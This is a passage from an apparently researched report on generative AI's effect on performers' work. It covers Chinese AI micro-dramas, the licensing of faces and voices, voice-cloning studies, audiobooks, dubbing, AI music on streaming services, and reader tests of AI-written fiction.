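| Ma | 80 episodes | over 400,000 | just over 100,000 |
| Tang | 60 episodes | 500,000–600,000 | as little as 200,000 |
| Xu | 100 minutes | 500,000–1,000,000 | 50,000–100,000 |

Some producers found that AI saved less than it first appeared to. The same prompt can give a different picture each time, so staff regenerate each shot until they get a usable one. According to 央广网, several companies that had tried AI went back to filming most of each new show and used AI as an aid.

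### Less work and lower pay

Nobody appears to have counted how many actors lost work, so the only evidence of the size of the decline is individual accounts. Seven or eight crews used to film at the same time at one Xi'an studio base. Ma found two there in March, one of them on a discounted annual contract. A studio owner quoted in PetaPixel's *AI is Killing Off Chinese Microdramas* said his business was down 70% from the year before. Caixin's machine-written summary cites a Xi'an executive for a similar figure, a 70 to 80% drop in monthly live-action shooting.

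Zhang Xiaolei appeared in roughly 200 micro-dramas in about two years, usually as a cruel billionaire. When Barmack wrote about him in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?*, he had one booking in 2026 and was growing chilies in a greenhouse for about 4 yuan a kilo. At Hengdian, daily pay for actors in small featured parts fell from as much as 600 yuan to 300, and actors queued for interviews to play costumed characters for tourists. Tang describes a production company that now budgets 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast of a live-action series, including extras, which is less than a tenth of what Wu used to spend on actors.

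These accounts come from people with a grievance, or from reporters who went looking for them, and they probably overstate the average loss. The 95% figure is almost no guide to jobs, because a surge of cheap AI titles could have produced it without any actor losing a role. If producers had kept filming at their average 2025 pace, they would have released about 8,000 live-action shows in the first quarter, and the 122,000 AI shows would still have made up about 94% of the total.

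### Share of titles and share of viewing

Viewers spent far less of their time on AI shows than the number of titles suggests, at least at first. Xu cites a figure from the Netcasting Association's first-quarter guide, in which AI dramas had 4% of "core plays". The commentary that quotes the guide doesn't define the term, so Xu treats the 4% as a rough order of magnitude. During the Spring Festival holiday, according to the research firm DataEye, there were about 50 AI titles for each live-action one, but the live-action shows drew 25 times as many plays in total, or about 1,250 times as many per title. Seedance 2.0 came out that same month, so few of the AI shows can have used it.

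By contrast, AI shows made up 38% of the 100 most popular dramas in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. That figure counts the hundredth most popular title the same as the first, so AI shows could fill 38 places and still account for a much smaller share of viewing. The two sources may also have counted different things.

Revenue is a third measure. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports DataEye's forecast that AI short dramas would take in 40 billion yuan in 2026, and The Standard puts DataEye's forecast for the whole micro-drama market at more than 120 billion. On those figures, AI shows would earn about a third of the revenue while making up more than 90% of the titles. That is still a large loss for actors, since shows with generated casts earned almost nothing two years earlier.

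Most AI shows on Douyin don't get enough plays to break even. In the first half of 2026 producers put 221,900 new AI dramas and animated comic dramas on the platform, and viewers played them about 516 billion times, according to 愛傳媒's *大陸AI短劇爆量卻難賺錢 半年22萬部僅1.3%回本 產能過剩掀淘汰潮* (2026). Only 2,886 of them, or 1.3%, reached the 50 million plays that DataEye treats as breaking even, and 1,055 of those passed 100 million. Those 2,886 shows therefore had at least 38% of all plays. DataEye warns that the sample covers mainly Douyin and that shows can also earn money on other platforms.

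A high failure rate is weak evidence that viewers want human actors, though, because most live-action shows failed as well. 侯 guesses that about one in a hundred was worth remembering. *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the vice-president of the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 micro-dramas released in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.5%. The two figures use different standards, but one hit in a hundred from the 33,000 titles of 2025 would be 330, so viewers can hardly be short of shows they like.

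The hits also suggest that viewers watch for things live-action micro-dramas can't offer. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, about five modern soldiers stranded in medieval China, had more than 4 billion views by November. Its six makers, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, released up to 100 episodes a week and used viewers' comments to improve later ones. No human cast could film at that speed, and the battle scenes would have been far too expensive for a live-action micro-drama. This is close to Trammell's prediction that machines will draw audiences away with new products. But nearly 90% of AI shows imitate live action, and most of those copy subjects that had already worked with human casts, according to 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026), which reports the Netcasting Association's second-quarter guide.

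Even some people with good reason to dislike AI dramas watch them. In ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), Oksana, a 26-year-old actress in China who had almost no bookings left, called them "truly good" and said she fell asleep listening to them.

### Software or subsidy?

Hongguo apparently withdrew its guarantees in the same month that Seedance 2.0 came out, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which of them emptied the studios. Producers who relied on guaranteed payments would have had to stop filming even without Seedance. But a subsidy cut alone would not have produced the 122,000 generated shows that filled the gap. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since Hongguo could drop its live-action suppliers more easily once a cheap replacement existed.

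Live-action production began to recover when funding returned. By September, according to Tang, Hongguo was guaranteeing around 300,000 yuan for a series with real actors and 100,000 for an AI one. Live-action releases doubled from April to May, the second-quarter guide reports, and an actor at Hengdian told China National Radio that filming there had been picking up since June. So part of the collapse was reversible, and part of it came from ByteDance's purchasing decisions rather than from viewers. But the new guarantee covers only about half the old cost of a live-action series, which is why cast budgets have shrunk so far.

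The association's guide also puts live action at nearly 40% of second-quarter releases, but those titles can't all be live action. Xu calculates that this share would mean about 86,000 non-AI titles in three months, more than twice the output for all of 2025. Xu suspects that the association moved animated comic dramas, many of them AI-made, out of the AI category. The same confusion affects the official figure of 94% AI-made titles for the first ten months, which doesn't fit the association's numbers.

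Government pressure further complicates the recovery, since live action may now survive partly because officials want it, regardless of what viewers would choose. In September Wang Xiaoliang, an official at the broadcasting regulator, called live-action dramas "the mainstay of quality productions", according to Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). He promised them financial support and dedicated sections on the platforms.

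The recovery has been uneven. In *AI要给微短剧“洗牌”？* (霍, 窦 and 杨, 2026), a producer in Hunan said that very cheap and very expensive live-action shows were surviving while mid-budget projects had stalled. In mid-2026, another producer told the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2026) that his company now planned to make about five live-action shows a month, with top actors only, at 1 million to 1.5 million yuan each, and use the profits to keep its AI projects going.

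Labels may eventually provide a better test of whether viewers care about human actors. Before September, many viewers could not tell whether a show was AI-generated. *AI redefines China's booming micro drama industry* quotes one viewer of a hit that reached 100 million views in 12 hours: "I didn't even realize it was AI-generated at first". Since 1 September, rules have required labels on AI shows, and Hongguo lets viewers choose between AI and human categories. If viewers cared, time spent on AI shows should have dropped after that date, assuming quality stayed the same. Hongguo must have those numbers but does not appear to have published them. Its total audience doubled in a year to 168 million daily users in July, which gives no sign that viewers are leaving over AI, though that figure also covers live-action shows.

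### What a face costs

Producers who no longer hire actors still buy their faces. A casting director offered Dai 500 yuan, about $74, for a year's use of hers in AI dramas. In Hengdian's good days an ordinary supporting actor earned more than that in a day. Tang gives the usual prices:

| Whose face | Price | What the producer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown people | 10,000 yuan for 50 faces | One drama, with perpetual rights |
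| Unknown actor | 500–1,500 yuan | One project |
| Minor actor or influencer | 3,000–5,000 yuan | One project |
| Joey Wang | reportedly a seven-figure sum | Three years |

Wang became famous with the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story* and retired in 2004. In July 2026 she licensed her likeness from her twenties and thirties to a video-game company, on terms that limited how it could be used. If her fee was in yuan, it was at least 333,000 a year, more than 650 times Dai's offer. An unknown face costs 200 yuan at the bulk price.

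Producers pay for unknown faces that a generator could invent for free, partly for legal reasons. Invented faces drift towards famous ones because the models learned from pictures of famous people. A producer told 新民周刊 that some of his AI leads had turned into a recognisable star halfway through a show, and that automatic review then rejected the show for infringing the star's rights. With a licensed face, a producer has a licence to show if anyone complains, so an unknown actor is mostly selling a form of insurance. Its price should keep falling as the supply grows, and a casting agent surnamed Liu told Tang that he expects this. He advises unknown actors to sell early and established ones to hold back, since every licence reduces the number of real roles they will get.

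A replica of a famous face has more lasting value, because viewers recognise it. It can also take work from other actors. When a game or film uses Wang as she looked in 1987, a young actress doesn't get the part. Replicas of dead actors can take work in the same way. *Rogue One*, the 2016 *Star Wars* film, brought back Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, by laying a digital version of his face over another actor's performance. That method still needed an actor on set, but a video generator may not.

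### Generated performers with names

AI-generated performers can attract their own fans. The generated lead of *The Girl Who Was Laid Off*, a hit of summer 2026, became a Douyin influencer with more than 500,000 followers. Yang, an actress who turned to producing when she could no longer find enough roles, thinks this will be hard to repeat. She told Tang that plenty of later AI shows looked as good, but none got the same attention. Fame seems to be as scarce for generated performers as for human ones, as Adler's theory of stardom would predict.

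The Shanghai company Youhug Media announced two AI actors, Qin Lingyue and Lin Xiyan, and planned 60 short productions for them. Viewers accused the company of copying the features of real stars.

The best-known example in Hollywood is Tilly Norwood, an AI actor that the British studio Particle6 unveiled in 2025 after making about 2,000 versions. Reuters' *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) reports that no one had cast the character in a film by July 2026. That month, Particle6 announced that it would make one itself, a comedy called *Misaligned*, with human directors, writers and editors, according to *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* (Cerrullo, 2026). Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, said that AI can support this kind of film "only with substantial amounts of human craft". The plan would mainly eliminate acting jobs.

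The actors' union SAG-AFTRA said that "audiences aren't interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience", as quoted in The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*. The union has an interest in this being true and gave no viewing figures. Polls wouldn't settle the question either, since people can say they disapprove of AI actors and still watch them. Studios' decisions are slightly better evidence. After a year of publicity, no outside producer had given the AI actor Norwood a part, but producers might have been worried about the union or bad press rather than the audience.

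Western viewers do watch generated actors on their phones. Li Ruoqie, who heads a Chinese production company, told Xinhua that one of its AI micro-dramas, about vampires, had passed 15 million views on TikTok after the company entered the North American market.

### Feature films

AI has not yet had a comparable success in cinemas. Gong Yu, chief executive of the Chinese streaming company iQiyi, said in an April 2026 interview that a full-length AI film could be a hit by the autumn (杨, 2026, *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*). *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI feature in cinemas, opened on 23 October and had taken 1.8 million yuan, about $265,000, by 11 November. If tickets cost 40 yuan, about 45,000 people saw it, in a country where hundreds of millions watch AI dramas on their phones.

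One film can't establish that audiences will accept a generated cast for two minutes but not for two hours. Xinhua lists several faults of long AI productions, including faces that change between shots, unnatural movement and gaps in the plot, which would put viewers off whatever they thought of AI. Cinema-goers also pay before they see the film, and a famous actor is one of the few assurances that it will be worth the ticket. A generated cast can't offer that until one of its members becomes famous. PetaPixel takes the success of Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* as a sign that Western audiences still want films made by people, but that film also had a famous director, well-known stars and no AI rival of similar quality.

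Film stars therefore look much safer than micro-drama actors at the end of 2026. Their fame could continue to protect them, but the protection they get from AI's technical faults will probably not last.

### Extras, stunts and models

Extras are losing work because, as Dai told Tang, "no one really pays attention to them". Studios filled battlefields with digital soldiers as early as the *Lord of the Rings* films, but the effects were expensive, so hiring 20 people to sit in a restaurant was still cheaper. Video generators remove the cost advantage of hiring people.

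Stunt performers face a similar threat. Wang Yushun, a director of micro-dramas, asked an AI model for a scene in which a horse charges into a trench to rescue a general, and it generated the whole sequence, including the collision with an enemy soldier. He told Resonate that the technology might replace some of the most difficult and expensive scenes. He has since laid off crew and now makes both AI and live-action shows.

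This mixed method may become the normal way to make cheap drama. One company in Hangzhou films its main actors for five or six days, then spends 15 to 30 days on AI work. The company says this cuts the cost of effects and locations by nearly 60%. The leads keep their jobs under this method, but the people around them may not, and over time that could also reduce the supply of leads. Xing Tang, a newcomer at Hengdian who works as an extra while she waits for a speaking part, said, "I can't become a star by selling my face to AI."

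Photographic models are in much the same position as extras. In August 2025 *Vogue* ran an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess with an AI-generated model, disclosed in small print. The advertisement drew complaints, but a brand will weigh those against the cost of hiring a model, a photographer and a studio for a day. Also in 2025, the retailer H&M announced digital twins of 30 real models, who would own the rights to them. That protects those 30 people, but their twins can appear in any number of pictures that other models might have posed for.

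Advertisers have less reason than film producers to worry about what audiences think of the cast, because they give their work away and want only attention. Four young people in China made *Rescuing the Fox on the Snowy Mountain*, a comic AI film about a woodcutter and the vengeful spirit of a braised duck, to sell duck. According to The Standard, it drew more than 5 billion views, and the singer Jolin Tsai joined in the craze. Famous endorsers should keep their contracts because the advertiser is paying for their names, but that doesn't protect the unknown models and actors who used to fill the rest of the advertisement.

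## Can a voice or a song be sold without the person?

Even an advertisement with no human cast usually needs a voice to read the slogan and music to play under it, and AI can supply both. Listeners are used to hearing narrators and singers without seeing them, so a generated voice doesn't need a convincing face or body. Whether it can replace a person depends on how much of the price buyers were paying for the sound rather than for the person who made it.

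### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning means generating new speech or singing in a real person's voice from recordings of that person. Developers first train a model on transcribed recordings of a very large number of people. In many systems, software cuts the audio into tiny slices and gives each slice a code, so that speech becomes a string of symbols, rather like text. By learning to predict the codes, the model learns how words sound and how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm. *OmniVoice* (2026) describes a system trained on 581,000 hours (about 66 years) of speech in 646 languages.

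The trained model can then copy a voice that wasn't in its training data. According to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), current systems need a clip of only 3 to 10 seconds. The user supplies the clip and a new text, the model generates codes that fit both, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. The model doesn't have to be retrained for each new person, so adding a voice costs almost nothing.

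*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a voice-cloning model take the speaker's identity from a recorded clip and the delivery from the text. An ordinary cloning model given a flat clip reads even a dramatic line flatly. Retraining a model to take more of its delivery from the text raised its score for emotion on a standard test from 18.5 to 81.2, but the result sounded less like the original speaker. Listeners' ratings of the likeness fell from 4.00 to 3.80, and an automatic measure fell further.

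That loss matters to a company that has paid for a film star's voice, but a publisher that only wants a good reading has no original voice to match, so it gets the better acting without that drawback.

### Can listeners tell?

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played British listeners single sentences in the voices of 40 real people, clones of those voices, and 40 voices that software had invented. In the experiment that mixed all three, listeners judged the real voices human 72% of the time, the clones 70% and the invented voices 39%. So they could hardly tell the clones from real people, but they often recognized the invented voices as artificial.

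This gives voice companies a reason to pay real people for recordings, but it may not last, because the test took place in October 2024 and voice generators have improved since. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and other small noises from every recording, which may have made the real people harder to recognise as human.

It is easier for an AI voice to sound human than to sound like a particular person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings, based on the voices of 100 celebrities, came from the same speaker.

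| What listeners compared | Share who heard the same person |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 26% |

The clones closed about three quarters of the gap between a similar stranger's voice and the real person's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, which tested earlier clones, the typical participant mistook a clone for the real speaker in 83% of trials.

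Fans might be harder to fool than Tang and Groh's listeners, who could name the celebrity in only about a fifth of their judgements. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which participants heard a cloned version of a professor's familiar voice, and they correctly identified the clone only 37% of the time.

### Audiobooks

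Audiobook narrators look easy to replace. They read aloud for hours, and many listeners choose a book without caring who reads it. Publishers also have plenty of unrecorded books. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI narration*, puts the share of books with an audio edition at about one in 40.

American publishers had more than 750,000 audiobooks on sale in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, according to Audio Publishers Association figures in Price (2026), *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion*. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, suggests AI narration as a likely reason for the increase. Yet AI-narrated books brought in only 0.03% of sales revenue, or about $730,000. If even a tenth of the roughly 225,000 added titles had AI narrators, those titles earned about $32 each on average.

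So in 2025 AI mostly narrated books that could never have covered a human narrator's fee. People listen to some of them. Friedman notes in *US audiobook sales increased 9 percent last year* that Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced more than 50 million minutes of listening to AI audio. At ten hours a book, that is about 83,000 complete listens.

Sales revenue can't show whether narrators' fees are falling, because a publisher can use the option of a cheap synthetic reading to negotiate a lower fee with a human narrator, and the book still counts as human-narrated.

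The two main surveys of listeners give conflicting evidence about openness to AI narration. In Price's figures, the share of American audiobook listeners willing to try it fell from 70% to 61% in a year, and only 16% had heard an AI-voiced book. In an Audible-commissioned survey of 18,000 people in 11 countries, about half said they would try it, and in most countries interest was higher for fiction than for nonfiction. Dupuy (2026), in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*, takes the Audible result as a sign that resistance is eroding. But Audible benefits if publishers believe that, and people who say they would try AI narration may not buy it. Audible's chief content officer, Rachel Ghiazza, says that human performers will remain and that the savings from AI will pay for more titles.

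Publishers and studios have moved further toward AI than listeners have. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) reports on interviews with 85 audio professionals, of whom 85% use AI somewhere in production but only 17% use it in more than six stages of the work. Technology companies had promised savings of 85% to 95%, but users reported 20% in their second year and 50% in their third. Half of the barriers to wider use were limits set by authors, agents and publishers. These limits give narrators some protection that listeners don't, provided the book's author has enough bargaining power to insist on them.

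The German publisher Argon is trying to use synthetic voices to promote its audiobooks read by people. In November 2026 it began releasing 30-minute versions of classics, starting with works by Heinrich Mann, Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach and Arthur Schnitzler. According to BuchMarkt's *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026), ElevenLabs' software reads them in licensed voices, with an AI label on the cover and a spoken announcement. Argon hopes listeners will go on to the unabridged recordings by human readers, but the short versions could reduce sales of those recordings if listeners find half an hour enough.

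An audiobook can also be narrated by a clone of the author's own voice. *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026) covers this practice and voice actors' fears for their skilled jobs. An author's voice may interest readers more than a stranger's, so a narrator can lose the job without anyone copying her voice.

### Dubbing and video games

A dubbing actor has to match another actor's timing and feeling, and viewers notice when the match fails. In December 2025 Amazon withdrew AI-generated English dubs of several anime, including *Banana Fish*, after viewers mocked them. *KI-Einsatz im Streaming* (Leclere, 2026) reports that Amazon also removed the film *Deadly Patient* in July 2026 because its AI dub was so bad. These protests worked because the dubs were poor. They are little evidence of how viewers will react when a generated dub sounds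 right, and most viewers have no way of knowing who spoke the lines.

The German voice actors for the Netflix series *Stranger Things* have boycotted Netflix in a dispute over AI. People in the trade told the Stuttgarter Zeitung, in *Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?*, that AI isn't ready to take over but that this could change quickly. German dubbing actors have an unusual advantage because one actor often voices the same Hollywood star for decades, so audiences may miss a familiar voice even if they couldn't name the actor.

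Cloning also threatens that advantage, because a studio can now produce German dialogue in the star's own voice. The studio would pay her for a licence, and the dubbing actor would not be needed.

Video games need thousands of short lines, and studios would like characters who can answer players with unscripted speech. Embark Studios generated some of the dialogue in its 2025 shooter *ARC Raiders* from the voices of actors who had agreed to it. Critics complained, but players still bought millions of copies. People buy shooters mainly for the gameplay, so the sales are weak evidence that they liked the voices.

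In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that talked with players in an AI replica of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. His family had agreed to it. SAG-AFTRA objected that the company had replaced performers' work without bargaining with the union. The union secured rules on consent for replicas in its video game agreement that year. An impressionist could have recorded new lines for Vader but couldn't have talked with every player at once, so some of this work is new and would never have gone to human actors.

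### Advertising and radio

Victoria Lynn Carroll, a 35-year-old American voice artist, had worked full-time in voice and acting for ten years when jobs began to thin out. In 2026 she spent about a day recording for each of two AI clones. She now earns more than $4,500 a month from them, according to Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*. She gets a commission each time somebody asks a question in an AI app that uses her voice.

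Carroll had long held back because she didn't want to train her replacement. She changed her mind partly because clients kept sending her videos with an AI voice as a temporary soundtrack. Somebody was earning perhaps 15 cents from each, and she thought it should be her. The licences have made up for the work she lost. She is much better off than the actress whom a casting director offered 500 yuan for a year's use of her face, partly because Carroll is paid for each use and the actress would have received a single payment.

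Hers is one case, and journalists write about it because she succeeded. The income may also shrink as more people do this work. She says that people without professional experience can do the same if they have a good microphone, a quiet room, a pleasant or interesting voice and the ability to talk naturally for two hours. Many people could meet those conditions, and each newcomer gives the AI companies another voice to choose from.

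Small advertisers are a likely market for AI voices. A local car dealer wants a clear, friendly reading by tomorrow and doesn't need listeners to recognise the speaker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts voice artists together with other actors, so its job figures will not show how much of this work voice artists have lost.

Radio presenters sell something closer to company, since listeners hear the same presenter every day. In October 2024 the Polish station OFF Radio Kraków openly replaced its presenters with AI characters, then dropped them within about a week after public protest. The Australian station CADA broadcast a weekday music show for about six months without a similar outcry, using an AI presenter called Thy, cloned from an employee's voice, and not telling listeners. The story came out in April 2025 because a journalist asked who Thy was.

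In a 2026 survey by the research firm Sounds Profitable, most podcast listeners said they did not want AI-generated hosts, although 30% had used AI to find podcasts, according to Podnews' *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026). Listeners know many podcast hosts by name and follow them for their opinions. A radio presenter who only reads the time and the song titles between records is easier to replace with AI.

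### A flood of songs that few people play

Far more AI-generated music than AI-generated narration has been released. In July 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of a day's uploads for the first time on Deezer, a French streaming service that uses software to detect them (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Those tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of listening.

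Much of that listening wasn't done by people. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

The fraud exploits the way most streaming services pay, which is to pool subscribers' money and divide it among tracks by their share of streams. A fraudster uploads thousands of generated songs and programs fake accounts to play each one a modest number of times, so that no single song looks suspicious. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a North Carolina man, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million this way. The method existed before AI, but AI removed the cost of making the songs.

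Every such payment comes out of other musicians' royalties. Suppose the pool holds €100 million and AI tracks have 3% of streams. Without checks, the owners of those tracks collect €3 million. If the service excludes the 85% of those streams that are fraudulent, they collect less than €500,000. Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects, and it plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. A service with poorer detection would pay more to the owners of AI tracks.

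Deezer's figures probably understate how much listening AI music could attract elsewhere, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The low share of listening on Deezer therefore doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Before the end of 2026, Deezer also plans to let users remove AI music from their search results.

Listeners on other services do seem to have picked up some AI-generated songs. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the 53,000 or so people who moved to Deezer from rival services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people, and one track among several hundred hardly shows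 a change of taste. Still, many listeners evidently add these songs without realising what they are.

### Songs in the charts and money at stake

A few AI-generated acts have reached the *Billboard* charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI country singer called Breaking Rust, topped the chart of country downloads. So few people buy downloads that about 3,000 sales were enough. The AI singer Xania Monet entered one of *Billboard*'s radio charts the same month. A human poet, Telisha Jones, writes Monet's lyrics and produces the songs with the generator Suno, so AI takes the place of the singer and band, but the songwriter is still human.

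Legal and audience pressure can lead producers to use a human singer, as happened with the dance track "I Run" by the producers HAVEN. Many listeners thought they heard the British singer Jorja Smith on it. Streaming services removed the track after complaints in late 2025, and HAVEN released a new version with a human vocalist, which entered the British charts. The producers already knew people liked the song, so they paid a singer for a voice nobody could object to, much as micro-drama producers pay for licensed faces.

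In the survey for Deezer, 60% thought fully AI-generated songs should stay out of the main charts. Fans were less strict about human stars who use AI as a tool, and 45% would accept their favourite artist using it to produce, mix or master tracks. But 54% would object to a whole track made with little human involvement.

The largest estimate of musicians' potential losses comes from a study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, in which Deezer took part. It forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. AI-generated music's share of streams in 2026, at 1% to 3%, is far smaller. The forecast covers the royalties of composers and songwriters, so it would not include a session cellist's lost studio fees.

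CISAC's forecast is more plausible for music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks to film-makers, advertisers and shops. CISAC expected AI to take about 60% of their revenue by 2028, three times the share it expected on streaming services.

### Listening with and without labels

Ordinary listeners can't tell good AI-generated songs from human ones. In a 2025 test for Deezer, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to identify all three correctly. If they had to judge each song separately, random guessing would have been right on all three about 12.5% of the time. Listeners did worse than that, so the generated songs must have contained something they took as human.

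In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), some participants heard calm and upbeat music without being told whether a person or AI had composed it. For the calm pair, 80% thought the human piece was AI and 77% thought the AI piece was human. Of those who preferred the calm AI piece, 94% believed a person had composed it. One listener praised "tiny flaws that made it feel alive".

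Among people who misjudged which calm piece was AI, 79% preferred the AI one, compared with 14% of those who judged correctly. This could mean that people like music more when they think it is human, or that they assume a person made whatever they like, as with AI art. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would give human musicians any protection.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compares people who were told that the music was AI-generated, people who were told that it came from a soundtrack, and people who were told nothing. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label, so the AI label made almost no difference while the soundtrack label raised liking. If that holds for songs on a streaming service, compulsory AI labels may disappoint musicians, who might gain more from a credit that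 names the players.

In the 2026 survey, 80% of listeners favoured the labels for both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Yet 61% of streaming users said they would play a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity, and the proportion who wanted to filter such tracks out fell from 45% to 41% in a year. As with AI stories, such opinions may not change what people play or pay for.

### Why unknown voices and background music go first

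In much of this work, someone other than the listener buys the music. A supermarket picks the music for its aisles, and a video producer picks the tune for a cooking clip, whose viewers are paying attention to the food. The producer wants something cheerful, 40 seconds long and free of legal trouble, and an AI generator can supply as many versions as she likes. Human composers of such music have no fans who would complain if they were replaced, and the few listeners who notice the tune have no way to reward them.

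Anonymous speech works much the same way. The buyer doesn't care whose voice it is as long as it sounds human and acts well, and current clones can do both. Length and feeling still matter. A clone is a safer choice for a 20-second announcement than for a 12-hour novel with 30 characters, so narrators of demanding fiction should keep their work longer than people who record telephone menus.

A famous voice, like a famous face, is worth more because the buyer is also paying for a name. In November 2025 ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where companies can license well-known voices, including that of Michael Caine, who had retired from acting two years earlier. An impressionist or a lucky prompt might produce a similar voice, but a licence gives a company permission to use Caine's and lets it honestly tell customers that the voice is his.

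Licensing also lets a star sell more work than she has time to record. Suppose, with invented figures, that an actor charges $50,000 for a day's recording and has 20 days a year to spare, so she earns $1 million. If she instead licenses her voice to 500 companies at $5,000 each, she earns $2.5 million without going to a studio. The 480 extra companies pay a tenth of the old price, and some of them would otherwise have hired an unknown actor. But a voice that sells 500 products may soon add little to any of them.

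### Income without work

A licence may replace a performer's pay, but it doesn't give her anything to do. Carroll puts "zero hours" into her clones and thinks of the money as her retirement fund. Her $4,500 a month is closer to rent than to wages, because she earns it by owning something that other people use. If most voice artists lived this way, we would still hear plenty of human voices, but people would do hardly any voice acting.

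This is a good bargain for people who took up the work for the money, as long as the money lasts. Carroll earns about $54,000 a year from her clones, more than many working performers make, and she can still take whatever live or recorded jobs remain. AI companies would have found other voices if she had refused.

It may not last for many people. A studio that records 300 books a year might employ dozens of narrators, since each can read only one book at a time, but one licensed clone can read all 300 at once. Even if an AI company wanted 200 different voices to cover every age and accent, those 200 people could supply a market that used to employ thousands. Rosen described the same effect for recorded singers, but here the winners only need to be in the catalogue and needn't be famous or even especially good.

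Licences also depend on skills people learned through paid work. Carroll could talk fluently into a microphone for hours because she had done it for a decade. A clone recorded in 2026 will still sound 35 in 2056, as she wants. But a beginner who never gets work recording telephone menus and car advertisements will have fewer chances to become a narrator whom listeners ask for by name.

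## Do readers care who wrote the story?

Audiobook listeners hear the narrator, but a novelist appears in the book only as a name on the cover. Anyone can now have a language model write the text and put an invented name on it. Fiction is therefore a test of whether audiences value a human author they never see or hear.

### Judging without a name

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the main blind test. The researchers asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same assignment. Then 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without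 knowing which was which.

The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on one author's complete works at a time. The table shows how often readers picked the AI passage.

| Readers | Question | AI with a prompt only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
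| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The prompt-only percentages come from the published odds ratios, which make the preference look stronger. When readers must choose one of two passages, the odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 0.13 for trained writers judging quality therefore means odds of 0.36 to 1, or a 27% chance of choosing the AI passage.

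General readers slightly preferred the AI's prose even before fine-tuning, while trained writers clearly did not. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the trained writers changed their minds after fine-tuning because it removed the clichés and ornate phrasing they had used to recognise AI. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the trained writers would have charged for a novel, though someone would still have had to turn the output into a coherent book.

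Famous authors can take some comfort that the study compared the AI's imitations with human imitations, not with originals such as Atwood's own writing. The general readers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, so the 70% is an average over very different tastes.

A reader who sees one short passage in a blind test can't notice repetition from book to book. *StoryScope* (2026) compares the narrative features of human and AI stories, and finds that 24.7% of the human stories were among the most unusual tenth of all the stories, compared with 7.1% of the AI stories. Someone who reads 50 novels a year might tire of AI fiction even if she would choose it in a blind test.

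### When readers know

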